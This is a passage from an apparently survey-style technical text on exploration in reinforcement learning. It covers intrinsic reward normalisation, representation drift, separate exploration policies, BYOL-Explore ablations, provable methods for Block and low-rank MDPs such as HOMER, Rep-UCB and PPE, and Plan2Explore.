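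Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by the standard deviation of discounted returns instead of single rewards, because the value function has to predict returns. They also pass the features through batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each coordinate within a batch of data. This keeps the intrinsic reward on a similar scale in different parts of the environment.

Dividing the intrinsic reward by a single number can't undo a rotation of the representation. In the earlier E3B example, a 45-degree rotation gave the familiar hall and a new situation the same reward, and dividing both rewards by the same number leaves them equal.

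Normalisation can also hide the end of exploration. Belikov warns that normalising with statistics from the current batch can keep ranking episodes while their real diversity shrinks. Running estimates have the same problem after a delay. If every reward in the example falls to a hundredth of its size, the normalised rewards also fall at first, but after 1,000 batches they are back to about three quarters of their old level. The agent then pursues tiny differences about as strongly as it once pursued new rooms. Because normalisation keeps the intrinsic reward from fading by itself, the designer may have to reduce $\lambda$ over time.

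A lower limit on the divisor stops normalisation from magnifying small differences between returns. Keller and colleagues keep Dreamer's rule, which divides the policy's learning signal by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns, or by 1 if that range is smaller. With this limit, the reward's original scale matters again, which may be why they multiply ensemble disagreement by 10,000. A designer should in any case record the reward before normalisation, because only the raw values show whether it is fading.

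More data per update can also make learning more stable. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of copies of *Super Mario Bros.* that their agent played in parallel from 128 to 2,048, the agent explored much more of the game and discovered 11 levels. They compared the runs after equal numbers of updates, so the agent with 2,048 copies had also played 16 times as much.

### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

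A single policy that learns from $r_{\text{ext}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{int}}$ has to adapt whenever the intrinsic reward drifts, even if it can already open the door. Schäfer and colleagues (2021) proposed DeRL, which trains one policy to explore for intrinsic reward and another to learn the task from the data the first collects. Whitney and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar separation. RND is a compromise that takes less computation, with one policy but separate value functions for the two rewards.

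Using separate exploration and task policies protects the task from drift, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that the exploration policy still has to track a changing reward. The task policy also has to learn from actions it did not choose, and it may have little data on the consequences of its own.

A world model reduces the second problem, because both policies can practise in imagined rollouts. Keller and colleagues let agents explore *Craftax*, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, for 5 million steps without task reward. They then discarded the task policy, kept the world model and the replay buffer, and trained a new policy with 500,000 steps of task practice. The new policy scored 15.8 after exploration with Never Give Up, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. An agent trained on the task alone needed about 3.1 million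 steps to reach the same score. Exploring first reduced the task practice needed but took more steps in total.

### Showing the policy the reward's statistics

SOFE (Stationary Objectives For Exploration), a method by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, makes the intrinsic reward predictable instead of isolating its effects. It gives the policy the statistics that determine the reward as an additional input, such as the visit counts for a count-based reward. The reward is always the same for a given state and table of counts, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again, though with many more states.

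In their mazes of 32 × 32 cells, the policy receives a map of the counts alongside the map of the maze, and a second network extracts features from the count map. To test whether the policy used the counts, they gave trained agents a false count map that marked every cell but one as visited. The agents went to the remaining cell.

One maze required 75 coordinated actions to reach the goal, and no agent reached it without an intrinsic reward. Three of the learning algorithms, including one with a recurrent policy, came close to the best possible score only when they used SOFE. The recurrent policy could in principle have counted visits itself, but it still did better when it was given the counts. SOFE also increased the area agents covered in a large 3D world, where the counts came from a grid of 24 × 24 cells.

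Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL on DeepSea, an $N \times N$ grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and must choose "right" every time to reach the reward. With $N = 30$, random actions succeed about once in a billion attempts. The table gives average returns for the versions that use DQN, a common algorithm for learning action values.

| $N$ | 10 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
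|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRL | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| SOFE | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

SOFE does better than DeRL on the three largest grids, but its results there vary by about 0.3. With A2C, another learning algorithm, DeRL does better on four of the five grid sizes. SOFE is much simpler than training two policies, as DeRL does, but this comparison doesn't show that it is generally better.

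For E3B, SOFE gives the policy either the whole matrix $C$ or only its diagonal as input. The whole matrix has 512 × 512 entries, about 21 times as many numbers as a 64 × 64 colour image. In mazes whose layout and appearance changed every episode, E3B reached the goal consistently only with SOFE. In 100 photorealistic apartments that it had not seen in training, it also explored more with SOFE than without it.

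These experiments are closer to the problem of a learned representation, because E3B trains its encoder as it goes. But the reward depends on the encoder as well as on $C$, and SOFE doesn't show the policy how the encoder changes. A policy that sees $C$ can follow changes in the reward within an episode, when the encoder hardly changes. Over many episodes, SOFE may add to the problem. If the second diagonal entry of $C$ records visits with the key and the encoder's features then rotate, the same entry will record something else, and the policy has to learn to read $C$ again. The good results suggest that this happened slowly enough for the policies to keep up, but nobody measured it.

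### BYOL-Explore: learning the target

BYOL-Explore is the best evidence against freezing the encoder to avoid drift and accepting what the frozen encoder misses. It trains the encoder and the world model to minimise a single loss, and rewards the policy for finding situations in which that same loss is large.

An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a recurrent network combines these vectors with past actions into a summary of the history, $b_t$. A second recurrent network starts from $b_t$ and runs forward for up to $K$ steps. It receives the actions the agent took but none of the new images. After $k$ steps, a predictor outputs a guess $g_{t,k}$ of how the image at time $t+k$ will be encoded. A slow copy of the encoder, $f_\phi$, encodes the real image, and the loss is

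$$L_{t,k} = \left\| \frac{g_{t,k}}{\|g_{t,k}\|} - \frac{f_\phi(o_{t+k})}{\|f_\phi(o_{t+k})\|} \right\|^2$$

A stop-gradient keeps this loss from training the slow copy, which follows the encoder with $\alpha = 0.99$. Both vectors have length 1 after the division, so doubling the latent vectors doesn't change the loss, which always lies between 0 and 4.

The slow copy starts as a random network, so the agent first predicts random features of the future. This forces it to learn information that helps with prediction. The slow copy gradually picks up this information, which gives the agent more meaningful targets.

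The reward for reaching an image is the sum of the losses of the predictions made about it one to $K$ steps earlier. Guo and colleagues divide this sum by its running standard deviation, subtract the running mean of the result, and set negative values to zero. For example, rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1 have a standard deviation of about 0.35. Dividing by it gives 0.57, 0.85, 1.13 and 3.11, with a mean of 1.41. After subtracting the mean and clipping, only the last transition has a nonzero reward, about 1.70. The agent therefore concentrates on what it predicts worst and turns to the rest later. Like other normalisation, this preserves the ranking even when all the errors have become small.

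### The scores and the ablations

Guo and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore and on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight first-person 3D tasks. In each task, the agent has to handle objects in the right order to reach an apple, which gives the only reward. The objects' shapes, colours and positions change every episode. Earlier agents had made real progress on these tasks only with human demonstrations. A single BYOL-Explore agent trained on all eight at once and did well on five.

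The table gives mean scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the average human, with each game's score capped at 100%. All agents also received the external reward, and each result averages three runs.

| Agent | Atari score | Games above human level (of 10) | DM-HARD-8 score | Tasks above human level (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6% | 8 | 69.9% | 4 |
| … without clipping | 92.7% | 8 | 65.5% | 4 |
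| … predicting only one step ahead | 97.5% | 9 | 50.6% | 1 |
| … with a separate encoder for the policy | 80.8% | 7 | not tested | not tested |
| … with fixed random targets | 6.8% | 0 | 19.9% | 1 |
| RND | 78.3% | 6 | 14.4% | 1 |
| ICM | 57.4% | 4 | 12.4% | 0 |
| External reward only | 63.4% | 5 | 7.1% | 0 |

A variant that predicted one step ahead and trained on longer sequences beat the human average on all ten Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the standard agent scored 13,518 points, compared with 4,554 for RND and 160 without intrinsic reward. With no external reward, it visited more than 20 rooms. Removing clipping hardly changed the capped averages, but it lowered the score on *Montezuma's Revenge* to 5,093.

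In the version with fixed targets, the slow copy keeps its random starting weights, so the targets don't drift, but the results are far worse. On DM-HARD-8, this version got full marks on a navigation task, as RND did, and 4.2 out of 10 on a task with wall sensors. It scored almost nothing on the tasks that required using a drawbridge, throwing an object across a gap or hitting a ball, all of which the full agent learned. Guo and colleagues suggest that predicting random features leads the agent to explore space rather than objects. This fits the example of the key, since the whole image changes when the agent moves, while an object it handles may fill only a small part of the image.

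The result on Atari is harder to explain. RND also uses a fixed random target and scored 78.3%, and Burda and colleagues' agents explored Atari games well by predicting random features of the next image. Yet BYOL-Explore with fixed targets did much worse than the agent with no intrinsic reward, scoring 566 points in *Q\*bert* compared with 91,921. The fixed targets seem to have damaged the agent's ability to play as well as failing to help it explore. One possible reason is that the policy shares its encoder with the world model, so training the model to predict random features also changes what the policy sees. RND keeps its networks separate from the policy. Guo and colleagues didn't test fixed targets with a separate encoder, which would have shown whether sharing was the cause.

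The experiment is therefore strong evidence against freezing the target in BYOL-Explore, but weaker evidence against frozen encoders in general. The object-task results are the most informative, because RND failed on those tasks too.

Sharing the encoder also goes against the advice to block gradients, because gradients from training the policy on intrinsic reward then reach the encoder. The shared version nonetheless scored higher on Atari. Scaling the vectors to length 1 and using a slow copy as the target probably make it harder for training to manipulate the reward through the encoder.

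### After BYOL-Explore

Guo and colleagues claimed success for BYOL-Explore only in fairly deterministic environments. Jarrett and colleagues later confirmed that this limit matters by testing it in a small maze where four obstacles moved back and forth at random. The agent rarely got past the second obstacle, because the movements remained unpredictable however well it learned. A slow target therefore protects an agent from abrupt changes in its own encoder, but not from randomness in the environment.

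The hindsight version passed all four obstacles. It changes only the loss and keeps the encoder and the slow copy as they were. A designer can therefore treat drift and noise as separate problems and combine the remedies.

A slow copy may not be necessary either. Two of the three world models that Keller and colleagues tested learn without reconstructing images. Both take their targets from the current encoder, with a stop-gradient, and avoid collapse by requiring different coordinates to carry different information. Both supported useful exploration, but the version of Dreamer that reconstructs images generally did better. The study didn't include a slow copy, so it doesn't show which kind of target is best. Castanet and colleagues found a delayed copy useful for a different purpose, steadying the latent states that the policy receives.

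### Symptoms and remedies

To use the table, a designer needs a fixed set of stored transitions and a record of their raw intrinsic rewards during training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for all stored transitions rise together | The latent vectors are growing | Scale latent vectors to length 1, or divide the reward by its running standard deviation |
| The ranking of familiar transitions changes without new visits | The latent space has rotated, and the memory contains old latent states | Re-encode the memory, or compute the reward with a slow copy |
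| Stored rewards differ from freshly computed ones | The replay buffer contains old rewards | Recompute rewards when sampling |
| Raw rewards approach zero while normalised rewards stay level | Exploration is finished, or the encoder has collapsed | Check whether different images still get different latent states, and put a lower limit on the divisor |
| The agent visits every room but ignores objects | A frozen or poorly trained encoder omits them | Use a learned or pretrained encoder |
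| Task performance drops whenever the intrinsic reward shifts | One policy is learning from both rewards | Train a separate task policy |
| The agent stays in front of a random screen | Noise, not drift | Use ensemble disagreement or hindsight |

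## Learning states and exploring in phases, with guarantees

An agent needs varied data to learn a good encoder, but it also needs a good encoder to find varied data. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem for a class of environments called Block MDPs. Their algorithm, HOMER, alternates between training an encoder and exploring with it, and they prove that HOMER learns to reach every hidden state.

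### The Block MDP

A Block MDP has a small set of hidden states. Each hidden state $s$ produces observations at random from its own distribution $q(o \mid s)$. There may be infinitely many possible observations, so the agent may never receive the same one twice. The key assumption is that no observation can come from two different hidden states. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one per hidden state, and a perfect encoder maps each observation to its block. (Theory papers usually call this map a decoder because it recovers the hidden state.)

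The building almost fits this definition. The screen draws a fresh picture at every step, so the pictures count as noise in the observation and add no hidden states. But the view of the locked door is the same with and without the key, which breaks the assumption. An icon in the corner of the image showing whether the agent holds the key would fix this.

Treating the whole history of images as one observation, as Misra and colleagues do in a *Minecraft* illustration, solves less than it seems to. The history may well reveal the hidden state, but a Block MDP also requires each observation to depend only on the current hidden state, and two consecutive histories share nearly all their images.

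### A combination lock

Theorists often test exploration on a combination lock. In a simple version, the agent presses one of two buttons at each of 20 steps. One button is correct at each step, and the agent gets a reward only at the end of the episode, if all 20 presses were correct. An agent that presses at random gets the reward on average once in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 episodes.

Now suppose the agent has an encoder that shows whether it is still on track. It presses the buttons it knows to be right, then guesses. If a guess is wrong, the agent learns at once that the other button is right at that step. Each failed episode therefore reveals the right button for at least one step, and the agent opens the lock after at most 20 failures.

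Without such an encoder, the agent receives noisy images that are all new and have zero reward. HOMER has to learn the encoder from these images.

### HOMER, one time step at a time

For each time step, HOMER builds a policy cover, a set of policies that together reach every hidden state possible at that step. Once it has the cover for step $h-1$, it does the following.

1. It picks a policy from that cover at random, follows it to step $h-1$, takes a random action $a$, and records the observations $o$ and $o'$ before and after. It repeats this many times.
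2. It keeps about half of these transitions as they are. In the others, it replaces $o'$ with the next observation from a different transition.
3. It trains a classifier to tell the real transitions from the shuffled ones. The classifier receives $o$ and $o'$ only through encoders that output one of $N$ codes. The codes for $o'$ become the abstract states of step $h$.
4. For each abstract state, it trains a policy with an internal reward of 1 for being there at step $h$ and 0 otherwise. These policies form the cover for step $h$.

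To train a policy, HOMER works backwards from step $h-1$ to step 1. At each step, it uses the existing cover to get the agent into varied situations, tries random actions, and learns which action leads to the most internal reward if the agent then follows the policy already learned for later steps. Once all the covers are complete, HOMER learns the real task the same way, using the external reward.

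The shuffling trick works because the best possible classifier considers a transition real with probability

$$f(o, a, o') = \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)}{T(s' \mid s, a) + \rho(s')}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the hidden states behind $o$ and $o'$, $T$ is the transition probability, and $\rho(s')$ is the share of $s'$ among the next observations in the data. The probability that $s'$ produces this particular image would appear in every term, so it cancels. The classifier therefore gains nothing from keeping the random picture on the screen.

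Suppose half the data in the lock start on track and half start from the spoiled state. With random presses, a quarter of the next observations are on track and three quarters are spoiled. After the right button is pressed on track, the classifier should give an on-track image a probability of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and a spoiled one 0. After any press in the spoiled state, it should give an on-track image 0 and a spoiled one 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.57. The classifier could not produce these different probabilities if the encoder gave both images the same code, so the encoder learns to separate them without any reward.

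HOMER also avoids representation drift. It trains separate encoders for each time step and fixes the internal rewards before training policies on them. The policies take raw observations as input, so a later encoder cannot change what they receive. However, later experience cannot correct an early mistake. If the encoder for step 5 merges two states, the cover may contain no policy that reaches one of them, and HOMER may then miss everything beyond it.

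### Kinematic inseparability

HOMER merges observations that Misra and colleagues call kinematically inseparable. Two observations are inseparable if they have the same past and the same future, in the following sense:

- Backward: whatever mix of situations and actions came before, both observations give the same probabilities for which of them it was.
- Forward: every action leads from both observations to the same next observations with the same probabilities.

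The backward condition is enough for exploration. If it holds for two observations, a policy that doubles the chance of reaching one also doubles the chance of reaching the other. A single policy therefore maximizes the chance of reaching each, so the agent can merge them without making exploration worse.

Other encoders lack this property. In one counterexample by Misra and colleagues, the agent can enter either of two hidden states only by taking the same action, so an encoder trained to predict actions can do so without separating them. A policy rewarded for reaching the merged state can then visit only one of the two.

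An autoencoder can fail even with only two hidden states. Suppose an observation consists of one bit that gives the hidden state and many bits that are coin flips, and the encoder can keep only one bit. If the state bit is 1 nine times out of ten, always guessing 1 is wrong 10% of the time, while guessing a coin flip is wrong 50% of the time. Storing a coin flip therefore reduces the reconstruction loss more than storing the state does. These are worst cases, constructed for algorithms that work like HOMER, and Misra and colleagues stress that the same encoders may do well elsewhere.

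### What HOMER guarantees and what it solved

With high probability, HOMER's covers reach each hidden state at least half as often as the best possible policy would. The number of episodes does not depend on how many observations there are, but it grows quickly with everything else. One term of the bound is

$$\frac{N^8 A^4 H}{\eta^3}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\eta$ is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hidden state that is hardest to reach. For the building's 1,600 states, $N^8$ alone is about $4 \times 10^{25}$. As with R-MAX, the proof shows that the method works in principle, and nobody would use its numbers as settings.

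In practice, HOMER needed far less data. Misra and colleagues tested it on a lock with 100 steps and ten actions. Each step has two good states, whose right actions are chosen separately, and a right action leads at random to one of the next two good states, so the agent has to recognise its state rather than memorise a sequence. Leaving the good states earns a decoy reward of 0.1 half the time. Opening the lock earns 1, but random actions open it with probability $10^{-100}$.

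Within 10 million episodes, the standard algorithms A2C and PPO failed on locks of more than three steps. With RND as an intrinsic reward, they solved locks of up to 25 steps but not 50 or 100. An earlier algorithm with guarantees, PCID, failed at every length because it could not separate the two good states. HOMER solved locks of every length. At one step of the longest lock, the two good states happened to have the same correct action, and HOMER merged them, as the theory predicts.

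This is strong evidence that the phases can work together over a long horizon, but weaker evidence that they can do so when the observations are images. These observations were short lists of numbers (a code for the state and the time step, plus noise, all multiplied by a fixed matrix), and linear encoders were enough to separate the states.

### Refitting the features every round

HOMER completes one time step before it starts the next. Two later algorithms instead keep changing the representation as data arrive, which is closer to what deep agents do. Both assume a low-rank MDP, in which

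$$T(o' \mid o, a) = \phi^*(o, a)^\top \mu^*(o')$$

for two unknown functions that each output $d$ numbers. In a Block MDP, $\phi^*$ can list the probabilities of the next hidden states, and $\mu^*$ the probability that each of them produces $o'$. Low-rank MDPs are more general because different hidden causes may produce the same observation. But they don't allow for the hidden key, since the present observation and action must still settle the probabilities of what comes next.

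*FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) fits both functions by maximum likelihood to all the data collected so far. It then uses the learned model to search for policies that reach poorly covered directions of the learned features, runs them in the environment with random actions added, and refits the functions.

*Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021) introduced a simpler algorithm, Rep-UCB. After each episode, it refits the features and plans for the external reward plus an elliptical reward. The elliptical reward is a scaled and capped square root of E3B's reward, with a matrix that covers stored data from all episodes. Rep-UCB recomputes this matrix with the newest features each time, so rotating the latent space doesn't change the reward.

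Features can change in other ways too, and the proof has to cover all of them. With fixed features, the proof relies on novelty shrinking as the agent revisits the same directions. Suppose there are ten separate directions and the agent visits each 1,000 times. If the squared novelty of a direction is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, each direction contributes about 7.5 in total. The average squared novelty over all 10,000 visits is then about 0.0075. This argument fails if the directions change between visits.

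Uehara and colleagues therefore measure progress in the true features $\phi^*$, which the algorithm neither receives nor computes. They prove that the average intrinsic reward a policy collects is limited by its average novelty in the true features, multiplied by a factor that hardly grows with the number of episodes. This factor stays small because the model fits its training data. Novelty in the true features must run out, so the average intrinsic reward must too, however much the learned features change.

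The proof also requires less of the intrinsic reward than the proof for MBIE-EB does. With fixed states, the reward can be made large enough to cover the model's error at every state-action pair. Uehara and colleagues cannot guarantee this, because the learned and true models do not share a representation. They show that no policy's total value from the start of an episode is underestimated by more than an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The reward for a particular step can be much too low for a while, as long as the totals are nearly right.

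FLAMBE's proof also measures coverage in the true features. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the learned features cannot simply replace them, because a model can predict accurately with quite different features. They show that each round either covers something new in the true features, which can happen only a limited number of times, or confirms that the model is accurate everywhere any policy can reach.

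Rep-UCB has a much better bound than FLAMBE. Halving the accepted error multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by 1,024 for FLAMBE and by 4 for Rep-UCB, and doubling $d$ multiplies it by 128 and 16, respectively. But their tasks differ, because FLAMBE learns a model that works for any later reward, while Rep-UCB learns a policy for a single reward. Designers can let the representation change and still get reliable exploration if the agent keeps its data and recomputes the whole reward from them.

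### Choosing among candidate representations

A designer may have a few plausible state representations and not know which to trust. *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that receives a finite list of representations, at least one of which gives a proper MDP. Each representation may use the whole history, so one could be the agent's position and another its position and whether it has picked up the key.

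The UCB-MS algorithm uses the data so far to calculate an optimistic average reward for each candidate representation, then acts on the candidate with the highest figure. It removes that candidate if the reward it collects falls short of the figure by more than a proper MDP would allow. A flawed representation can stay if it earns enough reward, because the aim is to collect reward rather than to find the true states.

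Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If all $|\Phi|$ candidates have $S$ states, the regret of UCB-MS after $T$ steps is at most proportional to

$$D S\sqrt{|\Phi|\,A\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another. The best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$. After a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

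UCB-MS's bound grows much faster with the number of candidate representations than HOMER's does. A million candidates multiply it by 1,000, whereas HOMER's bound depends on the logarithm of the number of possible encoders, which is about 14 for a million. HOMER can score every encoder on the same data, but UCB-MS has to test each representation by using it to choose actions. UCB-MS is therefore suited to choosing among a handful of designs, and could not search through the possible weights of a neural network.

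### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

HOMER ignores a screen that shows a new random picture at every step, but not one that plays a film. A film's frames come in order, so the classifier can detect a shuffled transition when a frame is out of sequence. If the film has 1,000 frames, HOMER may need 1,600 × 1,000 = 1.6 million abstract states.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, analyse this problem. They split the hidden state into an endogenous part $s$, which the agent can affect, and an exogenous part $\xi$, which changes on its own:

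$$T(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\, T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

In their example, an agent walks past a pond. The agent's position is endogenous and the ducks are exogenous. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) uses the same distinction to analyse how models infer actions from videos.

Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), trains a classifier to predict which whole sequence of actions led to an observation. The ducks don't help with this prediction, so the classifier doesn't need to represent them. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, PPE treats them as leading to the same state and drops one. It then extends each remaining sequence by every possible action and repeats the process for the next time step. In the building, "turn left, turn right" and "turn right, turn left" end in the same view, so PPE keeps only one.

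The sequences have to be fixed in advance. If the agent turned left whenever it saw a duck, seeing a duck would help predict its actions, and the classifier would learn to represent ducks.

PPE needs a number of episodes proportional to $S^2A^2H$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $S$ counts only endogenous states. Its guarantee requires those states to change almost deterministically, with a deviation of at most $1/(4SH)$, which is about three in a million for the building with 50-step episodes. PPE also needs the observation to reveal the endogenous state. Without the icon, PPE could drop a sequence that ends at the locked door with the key because another sequence ends there without the key.

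Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on locks with 5 to 40 steps, ten actions and a set of slowly changing distractor bits. PPE solved all of them, while PPO with RND solved only those with 5 and 10 steps. HOMER, a version of HOMER with inverse dynamics, and a method based on bisimulation solved none within 500,000 episodes. In a 7 × 7 grid world with five coloured ellipses drifting across the image, PPE stopped merging different states after 200,000 episodes per time step. It still kept some redundant sequences, which wastes data but does not hide any states from the agent.

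Exogenous details sometimes matter for the task. Prices, unlike ducks, matter to a trading agent even though it has no influence on them. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, prove regret bounds whose leading terms depend only on the number of exogenous states, along with a matching lower bound. The contrast with PPE presumably arises because the exogenous part can be relevant to the task in their setting.

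### Combining any algorithm with a learned encoder

HOMER, FLAMBE and PPE each need their own proof. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is often impossible to add a learned encoder to an arbitrary algorithm that works with known states and keep its guarantee, even if the agent knows every transition probability between hidden states.

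Their counterexample has $N$ trees with $N$ leaves each. The agent starts at the root of a random tree and earns a reward only at the leaf whose number matches the tree's. But the tree numbers it observes are all shifted by the same unknown amount. With $N$ = 1,024, an agent that knew the true number would need no learning. An agent that doesn't know it can test only one possible shift per episode, so it may need about a thousand episodes. The desired bound would grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible encoders, and $\log_2 1{,}024$ is 10.

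This does not contradict HOMER's guarantee, because the bound grows with the number of hidden states and the trees have over a million leaves. Amortila and colleagues show that the combination is possible in principle when there are few hidden states or the MDP has low rank. It is impossible for many classes whose only structure is in their values, including those where a $\phi_{Q^*}$ abstraction makes the problem small, because the agent needs a good encoder to use that structure and the structure is too weak to help it learn one. Whether the combination is possible for bisimulation, another name for $\phi_{\text{model}}$, is an open question.

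They also give a general method, O2L, that works under stronger assumptions. It trains an encoder, freezes it while a fresh copy of the chosen algorithm runs for $K$ episodes, then trains a new encoder on all the data and restarts the algorithm. This is the familiar strategy of exploring, retraining and freezing in rounds. Each copy uses only one encoder, so it doesn't have to adapt to representation drift.

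O2L keeps the guarantee if the agent is shown the true hidden states after each episode, as it could be in a simulator. For an algorithm that needs four times as much data to halve its error when the states are known, O2L's bound on the data needed for the same improvement grows by a factor of 32.

Without that information, O2L can train the encoder to predict its own next latent state. To keep the encoder from collapsing to a constant state before the agent first finds a reward, Amortila and colleagues favour latent models that predict a high return. In a combination lock, a model in which some sequence opens the lock then scores higher than one with a constant state, and the agent tests that model. But halving the error now multiplies the bound by 16,384, and they do not know whether anyone can compute this objective efficiently.

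### Assumptions that deep agents break

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, notes that a good encoder reduces a Block MDP to an ordinary problem with a small table of states. The hard part for practical agents is meeting the conditions under which the proofs guarantee such an encoder.

Almost all the proofs assume realisability, which means the networks can represent the right answer. HOMER, for example, needs encoders that can separate the hidden states, and policies that can represent the best action for every internal reward. Agarwal and colleagues prove that low rank is not enough without realisability, because even a two-step problem of rank 2 can then require episodes in proportion to the number of possible observations. A large network makes realisability plausible, but only when the image shows everything that matters.

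The guarantees for Block MDPs also require the number of hidden states to be small. If ten movable objects can each lie on any of 100 tiles, there are $10^{20}$ arrangements, and a policy cover would need a policy for each. Deep agents have to generalise across such arrangements, and the proofs for Block MDPs don't address that kind of generalisation.

When an encoder assigns some observations to the wrong state, the errors also affect exploration. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) groups observations by clustering and notes that misclassified observations bias the agent's estimates. Its clustering recovers the hidden states from data collected by random exploration, which would be unlikely to reach the later states of a combination lock.

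Finally, the proofs assume exact optimisation. FLAMBE and Rep-UCB need the best-fitting model in the class every time they refit, whereas a deep agent takes some gradient steps on batches from its replay buffer. Better training may not close this gap. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) constructs Block MDPs in which exploring without reward is computationally harder than the matching prediction problem, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Even a perfect solver for that prediction problem would not give an efficient algorithm for learning from reward in Block MDPs. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes easing the computation by giving the agent the hidden states during training. A designer with a simulator can often do this, even if the finished agent will have only a camera.

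## Planning exploration inside the learned model

FLAMBE and Rep-UCB plan inside their learned models to reach whatever their data cover poorly. A deep agent can plan similarly in imagined rollouts, but without the theoretical guarantees of those algorithms. It can head for a place because it predicts something new there, whereas an agent without a model first has to reach the place by chance.

### Novelty after the fact

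Suppose an agent without a world model wanders into the third room of the building. It earns an intrinsic reward for getting there, learns that the doorway leads to reward, and comes back. But each visit makes the room more familiar, so the agent is returning for novelty that its earlier visits have already removed. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) call this retrospective novelty in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* and argue that an agent should seek out situations it expects to be new.

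*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) adds that such a reward only raises the value of actions the agent has already tried, so it does not encourage the agent to try an action for the first time. R-MAX avoids this problem by giving every untried action the highest possible value.

Their own method, VBE, gets a similar effect from neural networks without a world model. It draws several random action-value functions $f_i$ and trains a network $\hat{f}_i$ to learn each one from a reward constructed to match it:

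$$r_i = f_i(s,a) - \gamma f_i(s',a')$$

If $f_i$ is 0.8 for the current action and 0.5 for the next, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. Adding back the next action's discounted value, 0.45, gives 0.8, so the correct value of each action is $f_i$ itself. The agent then picks the action with the highest sum of ordinary value and $\max_i |\hat{f}_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)|$. This gap is usually large for an action the agent has never tried, and it can shrink to zero as the networks learn. VBE did better than RND on several classic exploration problems.

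A world model lets the agent look ahead by predicting the results of many actions in a row and checking for novelty at each step.

### The Plan2Explore loop

Plan2Explore, the agent that Sekar and colleagues built, combines Dreamer with ensemble disagreement:

1. It records a few episodes of random actions in the replay buffer.
2. It trains an RSSM on the buffer.
3. It trains five small networks on the same data. Each receives a latent state and an action, and predicts the encoder's output for the next image, a vector of 1,024 numbers.
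4. It runs imagined rollouts from replayed states. At each imagined step, the variance of the five predictions, multiplied by 10,000, is the reward. The agent trains its exploring policy and value function on these rewards.
5. It runs the policy in the environment, adds the new experience to the buffer, and goes back to step 2.

Step 4 works because the agent can compute ensemble disagreement without a real outcome. Prediction error requires one, so the agent can't compute it directly in an imagined rollout. To compare a curiosity agent in the same framework, Sekar and colleagues had to train another network to predict its reward.

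The agent can't predict what the fourth room looks like before it has been there. But if its data include picking up the key, it can simulate carrying the key to the door and choosing "open", and the five networks' predictions should then disagree. Suppose this happens 12 steps from now and the disagreement gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the start of the route already has a value of $0.99^{12}$, or about 0.89, although the agent has never opened the door.

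The agent computes each reward with its current networks instead of storing it, so the replay buffer contains no stale rewards. The five networks still have a changing target, because they predict the encoder's output, which drifts for the same image. Sekar and colleagues tried predicting parts of the RSSM's latent state instead and got worse results. They suggest the encoder's output may work better because predicting such a long vector takes larger networks.

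### Twenty control tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, using only camera images. The agent explored without task reward for 3.5 million steps. It then received the reward function for a task, applied it to its stored experience, and trained a new policy entirely in imagination. The table gives average scores from three runs per task, out of a maximum of 1,000. The second column covers the eight tasks that were also used to test a version of Plan2Explore that could plan only one step ahead from replayed states.

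| Agent | All 20 tasks | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 637 |
| Curiosity, with a predicted reward | 489 | 442 |
| One-step disagreement | not tested | 227 |
| Random actions | 342 | 218 |
| Dreamer, trained on each task's reward | 695 | 702 |

The one-step agent used the same intrinsic reward as Plan2Explore but did barely better than random actions. The curiosity agent, which was rewarded for surprise instead of disagreement but could look ahead, did much better. So looking ahead seems to have mattered more on these tasks than the choice between the two rewards. Plan2Explore beat the curiosity agent on only 12 of the 20 tasks, and random actions beat Plan2Explore on four.

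Plan2Explore's world model was also useful for more than one task. The agent did well at running forward, running backward, and flipping in either direction. A Dreamer agent that had collected data only while learning to run forward did about as badly as random exploration on the other three tasks.

These results were strong for 2020, but the tasks contain no random distractions, so the results don't test the main advantage of disagreement over prediction error.

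### Choosing a goal before exploring

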